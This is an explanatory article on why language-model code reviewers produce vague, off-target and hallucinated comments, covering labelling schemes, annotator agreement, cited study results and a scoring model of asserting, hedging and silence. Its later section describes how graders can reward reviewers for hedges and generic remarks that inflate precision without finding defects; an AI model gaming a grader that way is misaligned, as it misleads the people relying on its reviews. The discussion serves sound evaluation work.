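# Vague and hallucinated comments from language-model code reviewers: how missing context contributes and how to measure them

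## What a language-model code reviewer is given and what it returns

In code review, programmers read a colleague's proposed change to a program before it joins the shared code. A language-model code reviewer is software that sends such a change to a large language model and posts the model's reply as review comments. Some of these comments are accurate and useful, but others are too vague to act on, concern something the change did not touch, or are false. One suspected cause is that the software often gives the model little besides the changed lines.

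Code review is meant not only to find defects but also to improve the code, pass on knowledge, keep the team aware of changes and share ownership of the code, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026). Review used to be much heavier. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the formal inspections that Fagan introduced in 1976, in which a moderator led a face-to-face meeting after an overview and a round of preparation. Open-source projects such as the Linux kernel later reviewed code by email. A contributor posted a patch to a mailing list and anyone interested replied. GitHub, the code-hosting site launched in 2008, then popularised the pull request, a proposed change submitted for review with a title, a description and a listing of the changed lines. A reviewer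 goes through the files and comments on particular changes. The last step, according to GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request*, is to approve the pull request or request changes.

Missing context was a problem for human reviewers well before language models were used to review code. When people review code without a meeting, they depend heavily on what the author wrote down. Kamalı and colleagues describe reviewers' main difficulty as understanding why a change was made and how it affects the program's behaviour.

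Language models now do a good deal of code review. The publisher LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished the survey (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*). Some 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code that those agents wrote, a figure that leaves out organisations that use AI only to review code from other sources. On another question, 74% said they always or usually have a human verify what an AI review tool flags. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how far a change's effects reach. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, sponsored the survey.

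Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at one large software company in July and August 2026. Of these developers, 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on a pull request, and 82% had used AI for review themselves. The company encourages its developers to experiment with AI, so these figures are probably higher than elsewhere. Copilot accounts for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*.

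### A one-line change

A diff lists the lines that changed between two versions of the code. It marks each removed line with a minus sign and each added line with a plus sign, and it usually includes a few unchanged lines for orientation. The default is three unchanged lines, according to *Unified Format*, a page of the manual for GNU's diff program. Each block of a diff is called a hunk and covers one area where the two versions differ.

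Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, print a real hunk from a program in the Go language. With the unchanged lines left out, it looks like this:

```
@@ -204,7 +204,7 @@ func (d *RPCFactory) CreateFrontendGRPCConnection(...)
   ...
-   return d.dial(hostName, tlsClientConfig)
+   return d.dial(hostName, tlsClientConfig, false)
```

The numbers between the @ signs show that the hunk starts at line 204 and runs for seven lines in both the old and new versions. The rest of the header names the function that contains the change. Judging by its name, that function sets up a connection to a front-end server over gRPC, a system that lets one program call functions in another. The old code called `dial` with a host name and `tlsClientConfig`, presumably the settings for TLS encryption. The new code adds a third argument, `false`.

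The hunk doesn't include the definition of `dial`, so a reader can't tell what `false` means. It might turn off retries, logging or a security check. The hunk also doesn't give the reason for the change. Go has no optional arguments, so unless `dial` already accepted a variable number of arguments, someone must have changed its definition outside the hunk.

Code outside the hunk might explain the flag. pkg.go.dev, a documentation site for Go packages, lists an `RPCFactory` type with the same front-end function and another function named `CreateInternodeGRPCConnection`. Perhaps that function also calls `dial` but passes `true`. The flag would then distinguish two kinds of connection, and `false` would be the expected value here. A reviewer with only the hunk cannot check this guess.

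### Five levels of prompt context

A code review tool gives the model a prompt made up of an instruction to review and the material to review. Everything except the instruction is the prompt context, and tools differ greatly in how much they supply.

**The bare diff.** Liu and colleagues gave untuned models only the diff, preceded by a short request for a comment of at most 50 words that identifies concerns and suggests improvements. They also trained three models further on review data, limiting the input to 512 tokens (word fragments) for the smallest and the total text to 1,024 for the other two. A model given only the diff has the two `d.dial` lines, the lines around them and whatever it learned about Go in training.

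**A description of intent.** The next step is to add what the author wrote about the change. The template in *LAURA* (2025), a system for generating review comments, has slots for the pull request description, the commit message (a short note saved with the change), the file path and a hunk with extra surrounding lines. One sentence from the author about the new flag could explain what `false` means, but authors do not always write it. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 33% of respondents said that descriptions lacked needed context at least half the time. 47% of respondents thought this had become rarer since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 20% thought it had become more common.

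**The rest of the file.** *Sphinx* (2026), a project on pull request review, gives the model the title and description, the full original version of each modified file, and the new code. For the Go change, this helps if `dial` is in the same file, which Go does not require. Even then, the original file would show `dial` as it was before the change, so the model would have to find the new parameter in the new code. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) provides three fixed versions of the context for each of 350 pull requests: the diff alone, the diff with file content, and a fuller version that adds information such as test signatures. A tester can therefore have the same changes reviewed with each version.

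**Retrieved code from other files.** A search program selects pieces of the repository (all the project's files) and puts them in the prompt before the model starts. A common method is to pick passages that resemble the diff. For the Go change, such a search might return the definition of `dial`, along with several other lines that call `dial` and explain nothing. *AACR-Bench* (2026), which includes reviews made with similarity-based retrieval, identifies irrelevant retrieved material as a significant contributor to incorrect comments. LAURA instead retrieves similar past diffs with their review comments. These give the model examples of review comments but may not contain any facts about the code under review.

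**An agent that opens files itself.** An agent is a model that can call tools, read the results and choose its next step. GitHub's *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* (March 2026) announced this design, with tools that gather related code, directory structure and references as needed. GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* describes the intended procedure. The agent starts from the diff, forms a specific question, uses `glob` to find files by name and `grep` to find text inside them, and only then opens the relevant lines with `view`. On the Go change, it could search for the definition of `dial`, read it, and look up the other callers to see which value each one passes. Copilot's reviewer also reads linked issues and pull requests, which may explain the change.

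Everything an agent opens stays in its context, including files that turn out to be irrelevant. The agent also chooses what to read, so two runs on the same pull request may use different evidence. Anyone testing such a reviewer needs a log of what it opened to tell whether the model lacked a fact or had it and got it wrong.

### What comes back

The model usually returns a set of short comments, each attached to a line or a range of lines, sometimes with replacement code. It can also return no comments. Sphinx instructs the model to answer "No comment." if a pull request is entirely correct, and GitHub reports that Copilot makes no comments in 29% of reviews, with an average of about 5.1 comments per review. Some prompts are written to prevent poor comments. AACR-Bench reproduces one that rules out problems that only "might" exist and style preferences that the project's written rules do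 not require.

In their guide for annotators, Liu and colleagues say that a good comment often covers the concern, how to fix it and why it matters. The comments in this table are invented examples, all on the `d.dial` change.

| Kind | Illustrative comment | Reason for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Good | "This call now passes a bare `false`, and a reader can't tell from the line what it controls. Could you use a named constant?" | It raises a concern about the changed line, with a reason and a fix, and the author can check it against the diff. |
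| Vague | "This may cause issues with connections. Please ensure that it is properly tested." | It would fit almost any change to networking code and gives the author nothing specific to check. |
| Off-target | "Consider shortening `hostName` to `host`, since Go code tends to use short names." | The change did not affect `hostName`. |
| Hallucinated | "Passing `false` turns off certificate checking, so an attacker could intercept this traffic." | The diff contains nothing about what `false` does. |

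The vague comment consists mostly of hedges, or noncommittal phrases, such as "may cause issues" and "ensure that". It is useless partly because it is hard to prove wrong.

A real model's comment on the change was worse than any of these. Qwen2.5, an open-weight model that Liu and colleagues had trained on review data, wrote, "I think we should pass the `tlsClientConfig` to the `d.dial` function." Both the old and new lines already do this. The comment also doesn't mention `false`, the only thing that changed.

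### What counts as a hallucination

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definition of hallucination as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source provided. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something that can't be confirmed or refuted from the source. Qwen2.5's comment is intrinsic because the diff shows that it is wrong. The invented comment about certificate checking is extrinsic if the diff is the source.

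Ji and colleagues point out that extrinsic hallucinations are sometimes true. If the definition of `dial` shows that `false` turns off certificate checking, the comment is correct about the program even though the diff doesn't support it. For this reason, Ji and colleagues separate faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world.

In code review, labels such as "grounded" and "hallucinated" mean little unless the tester states whether the evidence is the diff, the whole prompt or the whole repository. A claim is grounded if that evidence supports it. A comment is hallucinated if the evidence contradicts or does not support at least one of its claims. Studies define hallucination differently. Liu and colleagues count a comment as hallucinated when it clearly departs from the input, and they put claims that need outside checking in a separate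 "Unsure" class. They would probably class the certificate comment as "Unsure", so their hallucination counts are narrower than counts that include every unsupported claim.

### Basic measures

Suppose a set of changes contains 24 known problems. A reviewer posts ten comments, and six of them each identify a different known problem. Its precision, the share of comments that are right, is 60%. Its recall, the share of known problems that it found, is 25%. A tool that comments only when the evidence is strong will tend to have higher precision and lower recall, so either number alone can make a reviewer look better than it is.

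The base rate is how common a label is in the data. If 80% of comments are sound, a detector that calls every comment sound is right 80% of the time. A detector with 82% accuracy on the same data is only two percentage points better.

Grading comments by hand is slow, so many studies use a model judge, a language model that grades the reviewer's output. Sphinx, for example, uses a judge to count how many checklist items a review mentions. The judge can make mistakes, so testers compare its grades with human grades.

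The usual statistic for comparing two sets of labels is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. With *p*ₒ as the observed agreement and *p*ₑ as the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

If two people each call half of all comments hallucinated, they will agree on about 50% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kumar reports a kappa of 0.75 for the model judge in SWE-PRBench. People can also find the task hard. When two researchers on Liu and colleagues' study labelled review comments in a first pilot round, their kappa was 0.36. It rose to 0.56 in a second round, after they had refined the guidelines.

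## Labelling vague, off-target and hallucinated comments

To find out whether missing context causes bad comments, a tester first has to count them, using labels that two people would apply in the same way. Liu and colleagues developed a decision tree for this labelling. It works well for comments that contradict the diff but less well for other failures, because it counts some vague comments as hallucinations and has no label for off-target ones.

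### The decision tree

The annotator needs the diff, the model's comment and the human reviewer's comment on the same change. The annotator gives each model comment one label.

1. Compare the two comments. If they raise the same issue and propose the same solution, the model's comment is *equivalent* and the annotator stops.
2. Otherwise, check whether the comment obviously departs from the diff, from the task of reviewing or from its own logic. If only outside facts could settle this, the label is *unsure*.
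3. If the comment doesn't depart from any of these, decide whether it is *informative*, meaning that it points out a concern or suggests an improvement. Compliments, general questions without a reason and questions that only seek to understand the design are *uninformative*.
4. If the comment does depart, it is a hallucination, and the annotator chooses a type.

The tree has four types of hallucination, plus a category for cases that fit none of them. The examples come from Liu and colleagues' annotation guide and results.

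| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input inconsistency | The comment conflicts with the diff, for instance by raising a problem that does not exist. | "I think we should use Trim() here as well", on a change that already calls `Trim()` |
| Logic inconsistency | The comment makes no sense, whatever the diff contains. | A request to test that a value is a `dict` and not a `dict` |
| Input repetition | The comment copies all or most of its text from the diff. | A comment that repeats a programmer's note from one of the added lines |
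| Intent deviation | The comment does not do a reviewer's job. | "This is a temporary fix." |

Many comments have several sentences, so the guide has rules for mixed cases. A comment counts as a review if it raises one real concern, even if its other sentences only describe the change. If its sentences deserve different labels, the comment gets the most severe one. In one example, a comment first states a variable's type, which the annotators could not confirm from the diff. It then warns that a line will overwrite the variable, but the diff shows this is wrong. The first sentence alone would be labelled "unsure", but the whole comment is labelled "input inconsistency".

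Two other rules favour the model. Annotators accept a comment that could refer to several places in the diff if it fits any of them. They also check it against the changed lines first, unless it clearly refers to something else. A comment that doesn't identify a specific line is therefore harder to mark as wrong than a precise one.

### Results for three small models

Liu and colleagues drew 264 changes at random from CodeReviewer, a collection of diffs and human review comments from more than 1,000 GitHub projects. Their three specially trained models each wrote one comment per change, 792 in total. One of them, CCT5, is a specialised model with 220 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The other two are general language models, Llama 3.1 with about 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion.

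| Label | CCT5 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the human comment | 1.5% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Informative | 9.5% | 9.8% | 8.7% |
| Uninformative | 20.1% | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| Unsure | 22.0% | 41.3% | 43.2% |
| Input inconsistency | 26.5% | 23.9% | 24.6% |
| Logic inconsistency | 14.0% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| Input repetition | 4.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Intent deviation | 0.8% | 17.4% | 15.9% |
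| Other hallucination | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| **All hallucinations** | **47.0%** | **46.2%** | **42.8%** |

Only 10% to 11% of the comments were informative or equivalent to the human comment. Liu and colleagues chose the sample size to give a margin of error of five percentage points at 90% confidence, so the gap between 47.0% and 42.8% is too small to rank the models.

The hallucination totals include comments that contain no false claim. "This is a temporary fix" may accurately describe a change, but it is useless as a review. Liu and colleagues count it as a hallucination because the model failed to do the task. A measure of how often a reviewer is wrong should exclude intent deviation and input repetition. That leaves 42.0% for CCT5, 28.8% for Llama 3.1 and 26.9% for Qwen2.5. CCT5, the small model, now looks much worse than the other two, mainly because 14% of its comments made no logical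 sense.

Intent deviation also overlaps with the uninformative label. Under the guide, a comment that merely justifies the change is uninformative, but one rule assigns intent deviation to a comment that calls the change a hack but the best option for now, which is also a justification. The choice matters because only one of these labels counts as a hallucination. Together, the two labels cover about a fifth of each model's comments (20.9% for CCT5, 18.9% for Llama 3.1 and 19.7% for Qwen2.5), none of which raised a usable concern. Within that fifth, CCT5's comments were nearly all uninformative and the larger models' were mostly summaries or justifications, though how the annotators chose between the two labels may explain some of this difference.

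Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger models drifted into other tasks because of their broad earlier training. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because CCT5's training also included summarising changes, using 1.5 million pairs of code changes and commit messages, and it almost never wrote a summary when asked for a review.

All three models date from 2024 or earlier. Liu and colleagues left out commercial models because of the cost, and they did not label comments from models without the extra training. Their percentages are not reliable estimates for a reviewer built on a model from late 2026, but the kinds of error have persisted. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied developers' replies to CodeRabbit, whose agent can draw on the whole repository, and found that developers still rejected comments as false, redundant or out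 of scope.

### Comments that the diff cannot settle

The unsure label covers 22% of CCT5's comments and more than 40% of those by the larger models. Liu and colleagues found four recurring patterns among the unsure comments.

The pattern most relevant to missing context is called knowledge overreach, in which the model's comment relies on a function, a default value or another fact that is not visible in the diff. One comment depended on whether `False` is the default for the setting `unbound_dimensions`, and the annotators could not tell without looking it up. In the second pattern, the comment doesn't make clear which lines it refers to, so nobody can judge whether it is correct. In the third, the comment is too badly worded to understand. The last pattern comes from the data, where the model's comment conflicts with a human comment that is itself unclear.

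The results depend heavily on how unsure comments are treated. The first row below follows Liu and colleagues, and the other two come from the same data.

| Treatment of unsure comments | CCT5 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them, count none as hallucinated | 47% | 46% | 43% |
| Leave them out | 60% | 79% | 75% |
| Keep them, count all as hallucinated | 69% | 88% | 86% |

CCT5 has the highest rate in the first row and the lowest in the other two because its comments contained fewer claims that needed outside checking. Two teams could therefore label the same comments identically and still disagree about which model hallucinates more if they used rates from different rows.

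None of the rows is simply correct. Leaving out the unsure comments assumes they are wrong as often as the rest. The last row is close to a strict definition, which counts any claim the diff doesn't support as a hallucination. It counts somewhat too many, since some comments were unsure only because of their wording or a poor human comment. A tester should report the unsure share separately and try to reduce it by looking up the missing facts.

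This second check also helps to separate possible causes. An input inconsistency usually means that the model had the relevant lines and got them wrong, as with `Trim()`, so giving it more files may not help. In a case of knowledge overreach, the missing fact may be in a file that the model never saw. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 32% of developers reported that incorrect AI feedback can result from a lack of implicit project knowledge, and 28% pointed to code or documentation outside the pull request. These are the developers' own explanations, which only a context comparison can test.

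### How well annotators agree

The tree was hard to apply at first. In Liu and colleagues' first pilot round, the two annotators reached a kappa of only 0.36, even though both had at least five years' experience in computer science and software engineering. A senior researcher then settled each disagreement and wrote down the reason. The team turned these reasons into the rules for mixed and ambiguous comments, and agreement improved in the second round.

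Liu and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.98, but that was after the annotators had discussed their remaining disagreements, so it shows that they could reach a consensus. The 0.56 from the second round is still the best evidence of how well two people agree when they work alone. The annotators then split the rest of the comments between them and checked each other's work, which is weaker than having two people label every comment independently.

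Annotators disagree even when the labels are simple. For *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), three experts sorted 60 review comments into bug hits, valid suggestions and noise. Pairs of experts agreed on 48% to 75% of the comments, before any correction for chance. A tester should therefore have two people label part of the sample independently and report how often they agreed before discussing it. If the hallucination rate moves by three points when the context changes, but the annotators disagree on a quarter of the comments, the difference may come from the labelling.

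### Vague answers and wrong details

Liu and colleagues' tree allows only one label per comment, so a comment that is both vague and false is counted only as a hallucination. In *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2024) let annotators give an answer more than one label. The study covers 534 OpenStack and Qt source files in which human reviewers had found security defects. The models received each file in full and had to report any defects with line numbers and a suggested fix.

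The labels cover answers from a May 2024 version of GPT-4 and a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Each model was given the prompt that had worked best for it. After leaving out files that were too long, Yu and colleagues had 1,263 answers from GPT-4 and 1,509 from DeepSeek-R1. They recorded 13 problems, of which these are the most relevant.

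| Problem | Meaning | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague statement | The answer does not pin the defect to a place, or its fix is too general. | 21.38% | 3.58% |
| Incomplete answer | A line number or fix that the prompt asked for is missing. | 20.98% | 1.99% |
| Unnecessary information | The text relates to security review but does not help to find a defect. | 86.38% | 63.29% |
| Irrelevant information | The text has nothing to do with the task. | 15.12% | 6.03% |
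| Incorrect fact | A line number, name or description does not match the file. | 6.25% | 31.81% |
| Groundless speculation | The answer assumes something without evidence. | 5.62% | 4.11% |
| Any hallucination | The answer has at least one problem that the study classes as a hallucination. | 20.19% | 36.45% |

One of GPT-4's vague answers was that "there are instances where error conditions might not be handled comprehensively", with no line identified. The code's author can't disprove or act on such a comment.

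GPT-4 made more vague statements, and DeepSeek-R1 hallucinated more. Yu and colleagues observed that GPT-4 tended to give a range of lines, while DeepSeek-R1 often named exact lines and quoted the code on them, which they suggest made it more prone to errors of detail. Which model looks better therefore depends on which error is counted. Any test of a change to a reviewer should count both, because a model can lower its hallucination rate by being less specific.

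The two models' percentages are not directly comparable because their prompts differed. GPT-4's prompt listed ten broad categories of security weakness, while DeepSeek-R1's had no such list. Some of GPT-4's unnecessary text reported that a category didn't apply. The percentages also count whole answers, which may each contain several findings, so they are not rates per comment.

"Incorrect fact" is a broad label too. It covers both wrong line numbers and descriptions of code that doesn't exist, and it would be better to record these separately. An author can often tell which line a misnumbered comment refers to, but a description of nonexistent code could lead the author to look for a defect that isn't there. In both cases the model had the file, so a lack of context does not explain the mismatch.

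Padding should have its own label because it wastes time even when every sentence is true. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, about 53% of developers reported AI comments that were overly verbose or complex.

Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works when an item can have several labels. Alpha rose from 0.40 to 0.80 after the annotators compared notes and adjusted their definitions. Each of the two rounds used only ten answers, so the second figure is a rough estimate.

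### Questions that ask for context

Questions are difficult to label because a question can be a polite suggestion or a request for an explanation. Kazemi, Lamothe and McIntosh (2025), in *Interrogative Comments Posed by Review Comment Generators*, compared model-written and human-written questions on changes to Gerrit, a code review tool. The models were GPT-4, Llama 2 and three smaller ones with extra training on review data. Most received only a diff hunk or a single function.

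| Purpose of the question | Human reviewers | Three smaller models | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a change | 63.11% | 40.00% | 14.46% | 13.64% |
| Ask for information | 23.30% | 56.84% | 72.89% | 84.09% |
| Make a point with a rhetorical question | 8.74% | 3.16% | 0.00% | 2.27% |
| Raise a hypothetical case | 4.85% | 0.00% | 12.65% | 0.00% |

On one change, a human reviewer suggested replacement code: "Cannot be list.sort(comparing(GpgKeyInfo::id))?" One of the small models commented on the same change, "This is a bit confusing. Does this work for a single GpgKeyInfo?" The code's author would have to explain the code to the model before learning whether anything was wrong.

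These percentages are shares of questions, which made up about 40% of human comments in the data and 48% of Llama 2's. If the labelled questions are typical, around 9% of all human comments asked for information, compared with roughly 40% of Llama 2's. The Llama 2 estimate is shaky because the sample was probably small. Its percentages are all multiples of 1/44, which suggests that about 44 questions were labelled. The prompt may also have encouraged questions, since one of its two sample comments was a question.

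Kazemi and colleagues think that the models asked for information partly because they lacked the project knowledge that human reviewers have. Consistent with this, between 14% and 22% of the models' questions were about the purpose of the code, compared with 2% of the human reviewers' questions. However, the study did not vary the context given to the models, so it can't show whether they asked because they lacked information or because they tend to ask questions anyway.

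Agreement on the purpose of a question was only moderate for most groups, with kappa between 0.43 and 0.66. It was lowest for questions from humans, perhaps because people often phrase suggestions as questions. Annotators can decide more easily if they rewrite the question as a statement. For example, "Could this be a named constant?" becomes "This should be a named constant", which is a suggestion. "Why is this needed?" can't be rewritten this way unless the annotator invents a concern.

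A request for information is reasonable if only the author knows the answer. If the answer is in a file that the reviewer could have opened, the question wastes the author's time. For a context comparison, annotators should therefore record where the answer was available, because asking after receiving the extra file is a different problem from asking without it.

### Style remarks and off-target comments

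A style remark may be correct and specific but unrelated to the change. Under Liu and colleagues' tree, it would still count as informative because it suggests an improvement, so a reviewer could raise its score by commenting on variable names.

The best evidence on surface style comes from a slightly different task. Amorim, Fortunato and colleagues (2026), in *High Agreement, Shallow Reasoning*, gave two models 146 pairs of Java code. Each pair showed a method before and after refactoring, which is meant to improve the structure of code without changing what it does. The models picked which version was better and gave reasons, but did not write review comments. ChatGPT 5-mini chose the refactored version in 91.8% of cases and LLaMA 4 Scout in 82.9%.

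In 33 cases, at least one model did not choose the refactored version. Four researchers read the models' reasons and sorted these cases by the apparent cause:

- In 13 cases the model judged the snippet in isolation, for example by overlooking data that the code shared with the rest of the class.
- In 10 it overgeneralised, often by treating code that had moved elsewhere as deleted.
- In 8 it relied on neat formatting or naming.
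- In 2 it misread the prompt or evaluated the wrong snippet.

The agreement rates are weaker evidence than they look. The refactored version was the expected answer for every pair and always came second in the prompt, so a model that always picked the second snippet would have scored 100%. The human reviewers in the underlying dataset had also confirmed that each refactoring was correct, which doesn't necessarily mean it was better.

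The list of causes is also limited by the prompt, which deliberately left out commit messages and surrounding code and included an instruction to consider "naming, structure, or style". It is unsurprising, then, that the models missed context and commented on style. One example of style bias also doesn't fit the scoring, because the model preferred the refactored version and the human reviewers supposedly rejected it. The categories are useful as a list of things to look for in a reviewer's comments, but the counts don't show how often style remarks appear in real reviews.

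Some tools label their own style comments. CodeRabbit marks its comments with headings such as "Potential issue", "Refactor suggestion" and "Nitpick", and *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) extracts them by simple text matching. This finds minor style remarks easily but does not identify off-target comments, because a nitpick can be about a name that the change introduced and a "Potential issue" can be about old code that the change never touched.

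The tester can settle most cases with two checks. A comment is off-target if the change neither created nor affected its subject. If a style comment passes that check but no written project rule supports it, it is on target but only a preference, and the tester should count it separately.

Developers may also reject a comment because they wrote the code that way on purpose. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) sorted 470 discussions of AI comments that developers had left unresolved. The most common themes were incorrect suggestions and intentional design decisions. An annotator who sees only the diff can't tell that a decision was intentional, so they also need the developer's reply or a document that explains the design.

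### Six comments on the running example

The following procedure keeps the useful parts of Liu and colleagues' tree but allows several labels per comment, as Yu and colleagues did.

1. Write down what counts as evidence, such as the diff. Don't tell the annotators which prompt context produced the comment, because they may expect more context to give better results.
2. Split the comment into claims. Mark each one as supported, contradicted or unsupported by the evidence. For an unsupported claim, note the fact that would settle it.
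3. Mark the comment as vague if it gives the author nothing specific to check or change. This includes summaries, compliments and questions without a concern.
4. Mark it as off-target if its concern is something that the change did not affect.
5. Look up the missing facts in the repository and record a second verdict next to the first one.

The procedure leaves out the comparison with a human comment. That step settled only 11 of the 792 cases in Liu and colleagues' study, and a model can find a real problem that the human reviewer missed.

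The six comments below are invented and concern the change from `d.dial(hostName, tlsClientConfig)` to `d.dial(hostName, tlsClientConfig, false)`. The evidence is the diff.

| Comment | Label under the tree | Label under the procedure | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "`false` is hard-coded here. Please add a note on what it controls, because the call doesn't show it." | Informative | Good | The diff supports the concern, and the author knows what to do. |
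| "This change passes `false` to `d.dial` as a third argument." | Intent deviation, so a hallucination | Vague | The claim is true, but the comment raises no concern. |
| "Why is this change needed?" | Uninformative | Vague | The question would fit any change and names no problem. |
| "Please leave a blank line before `return`." | Informative | Off-target | The change did not affect the spacing. |
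| "The new call no longer passes the host name, so the connection will fail." | Input inconsistency | Hallucinated | The added line still contains `hostName`. |
| "Any other code that calls `dial` with two arguments will no longer compile." | Unsure | Unsupported by the diff | The definition of `dial` is missing. |

The last comment is the borderline case. An annotator who knows Go might accept it because the new call has one more argument than the old one. But if `dial` accepts a variable number of arguments, calls with two will still compile and the comment is wrong.

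The comment is hallucinated under the strict definition if the diff is the only evidence, because the diff does not show which kind of function `dial` is. If the repository also counts as evidence, the label depends on how `dial` is defined there. If `dial` now requires exactly three arguments, the comment is correct, though it may still be of little use because the compiler would report the same problem.

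## Why missing information leads to guesses, hedges and generic remarks

The hunk with the `d.dial` change doesn't show what `false` does. A reviewer that sees only this hunk might suspect that `false` turns off certificate checking. It could then state this as fact, hedge, ask the author, make a remark that is true of almost any code, or stay silent. The best choice depends on how likely the suspicion is to be true and on how a grader scores each kind of response.

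### The choice in numbers

Suppose the defect is real with probability 0.3, given the prompt. Of ten changes that look exactly like this one, about three have the defect. A correct finding earns 1 point, a false alarm costs *c* points and silence earns 0. The expected score for asserting the defect is

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × *c* = 0.3 − 0.7*c*.

Asserting is therefore worthwhile only when *c* is below 3/7, or about 0.43. For any probability *p*, the break-even value of *c* is *p* / (1 − *p*).

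Scores for the other responses need a few more assumptions. In the table below, a hedge earns half a point if the defect is real and zero if it isn't. A question loses 0.2 points for taking up the author's time, and the answer always reveals whether the defect is real. A generic remark earns 0.05 points because the grader gives a little credit for any true statement.

| Response | Expected score | If *c* = 0.2 | If *c* = 1 |
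|---|---|---|---|
| Assert: "`false` turns off certificate checking." | 0.3 − 0.7*c* | 0.16 | −0.40 |
| Hedge: "This may weaken security." | 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Ask: "Does `false` turn off certificate checking?" | 0.3 − 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Generic remark: "Please make sure this is tested." | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asserting scores slightly better than hedging when the false-alarm penalty *c* is small. Hedging scores best when *c* is large, but only because this grader never penalises a wrong hedge. If the grader halved both the credit and the penalty for hedging, a hedge would score 0.15 − 0.35*c*, half the score for asserting. Hedging would then never be the best choice, because asserting would beat it when *c* is below 3/7 and silence would beat it when *c* is above 3/7.

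Generic remarks score well under any grader that checks only whether a comment is true. If a reviewer posts ten comments and six are right, its precision is 60%. If it adds ten remarks like "Please make sure this is tested" and the grader counts them all as right, its precision rises to 16 out of 20, or 80%, although it has found no more defects. If the grader instead deducts points for the author's reading time, posting nothing scores better than posting a generic remark.

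A model doesn't have to do this arithmetic to behave as if it had. Training that rewards higher-scoring responses makes those responses more common.

### What the definition of `dial` changes

Now suppose the prompt also contains the definition of `dial`, and that this settles the question. The reviewer asserts the defect in three cases out of ten, earning a point each time, and stays silent in the other seven. Its average score is 0.3 whatever the penalty for a false alarm. Without the definition, the better of asserting and staying silent scored 0.16 at *c* = 0.2 and 0 at *c* = 1, so the definition raises the average score by 0.14 points at *c* = 0.2 and by 0.3 at *c* = 1.

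The definition also removes the reason to hedge, since plainly stating a confirmed defect scores twice as much as hedging. The reviewer still has a reason to make generic remarks, because in the seven cases without a defect a generic remark scores 0.05 and silence scores 0. More context alone won't stop generic remarks if graders reward them.

Often the extra material only makes the defect more or less likely, and then it is useful only if it can change the response. Suppose that in a quarter of cases the name of the new parameter suggests encryption and raises the probability of a defect to 0.9, while in the rest it suggests something else and lowers the probability to 0.1. The average is still 0.3. At *c* = 1, the reviewer should assert the defect only in the first group, for an average of 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.2 points, compared with 0 when it doesn't know the name. At *c* = 0.05, asserting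 the defect has a positive expected score in both groups, so the reviewer should assert it whatever the name is, and knowing the name adds no points.

### The limit on any reviewer and its converse

On average, a reviewer can't do better than the best guess its prompt allows. Two programs might contain the same hunk, but `false` turns off certificate checking in one and logging in the other. A model that receives only the hunk gets the same prompt in both cases, so any given comment is equally likely for either program, and better reasoning can't help the model distinguish them.

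The best guess also draws on what the model learned in training. A model trained on this project's public code might know what `false` means without seeing the definition, and a stronger model can infer more from the names in the hunk. When the model has never seen the code, missing context can severely limit how accurate its best guess is.

The converse is that free extra information never makes an ideal reasoner worse off on average. Write *x* for the original prompt, *y* for the extra material, *a* for a response and *u* for its score. Then

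E[ max over *a* of E(*u* | *a*, *x*, *y*) ] ≥ max over *a* of E(*u* | *a*, *x*),

where E is an expected value and the outer one on the left averages over what *y* might turn out to be. The reason is simple. The reasoner can always ignore *y* and respond as before, so it changes its response only when it expects to gain.

This holds only on average, since a misleading parameter name can still turn a right guess into a wrong one. It also doesn't account for the effort of reading, and it depends on sound grading. If a grader's list of known problems omits a defect that only the definition reveals, a reviewer that finds the defect will lose points for it. If the grading is sound and a model's reviews still get worse on average with accurate material added, the model has failed to use that material properly. Comparing reviews with and without the added material can reveal this failure.

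### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess because their training and evaluation reward guessing. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. It can't work out facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday, from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong right after pretraining.

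The meaning of `false` in one project's `dial` function is somewhat arbitrary, like a birthday, because a programmer chose it. It is less arbitrary than a birthday because programmers tend to follow conventions, but if the repository is private, the model may never have seen it.

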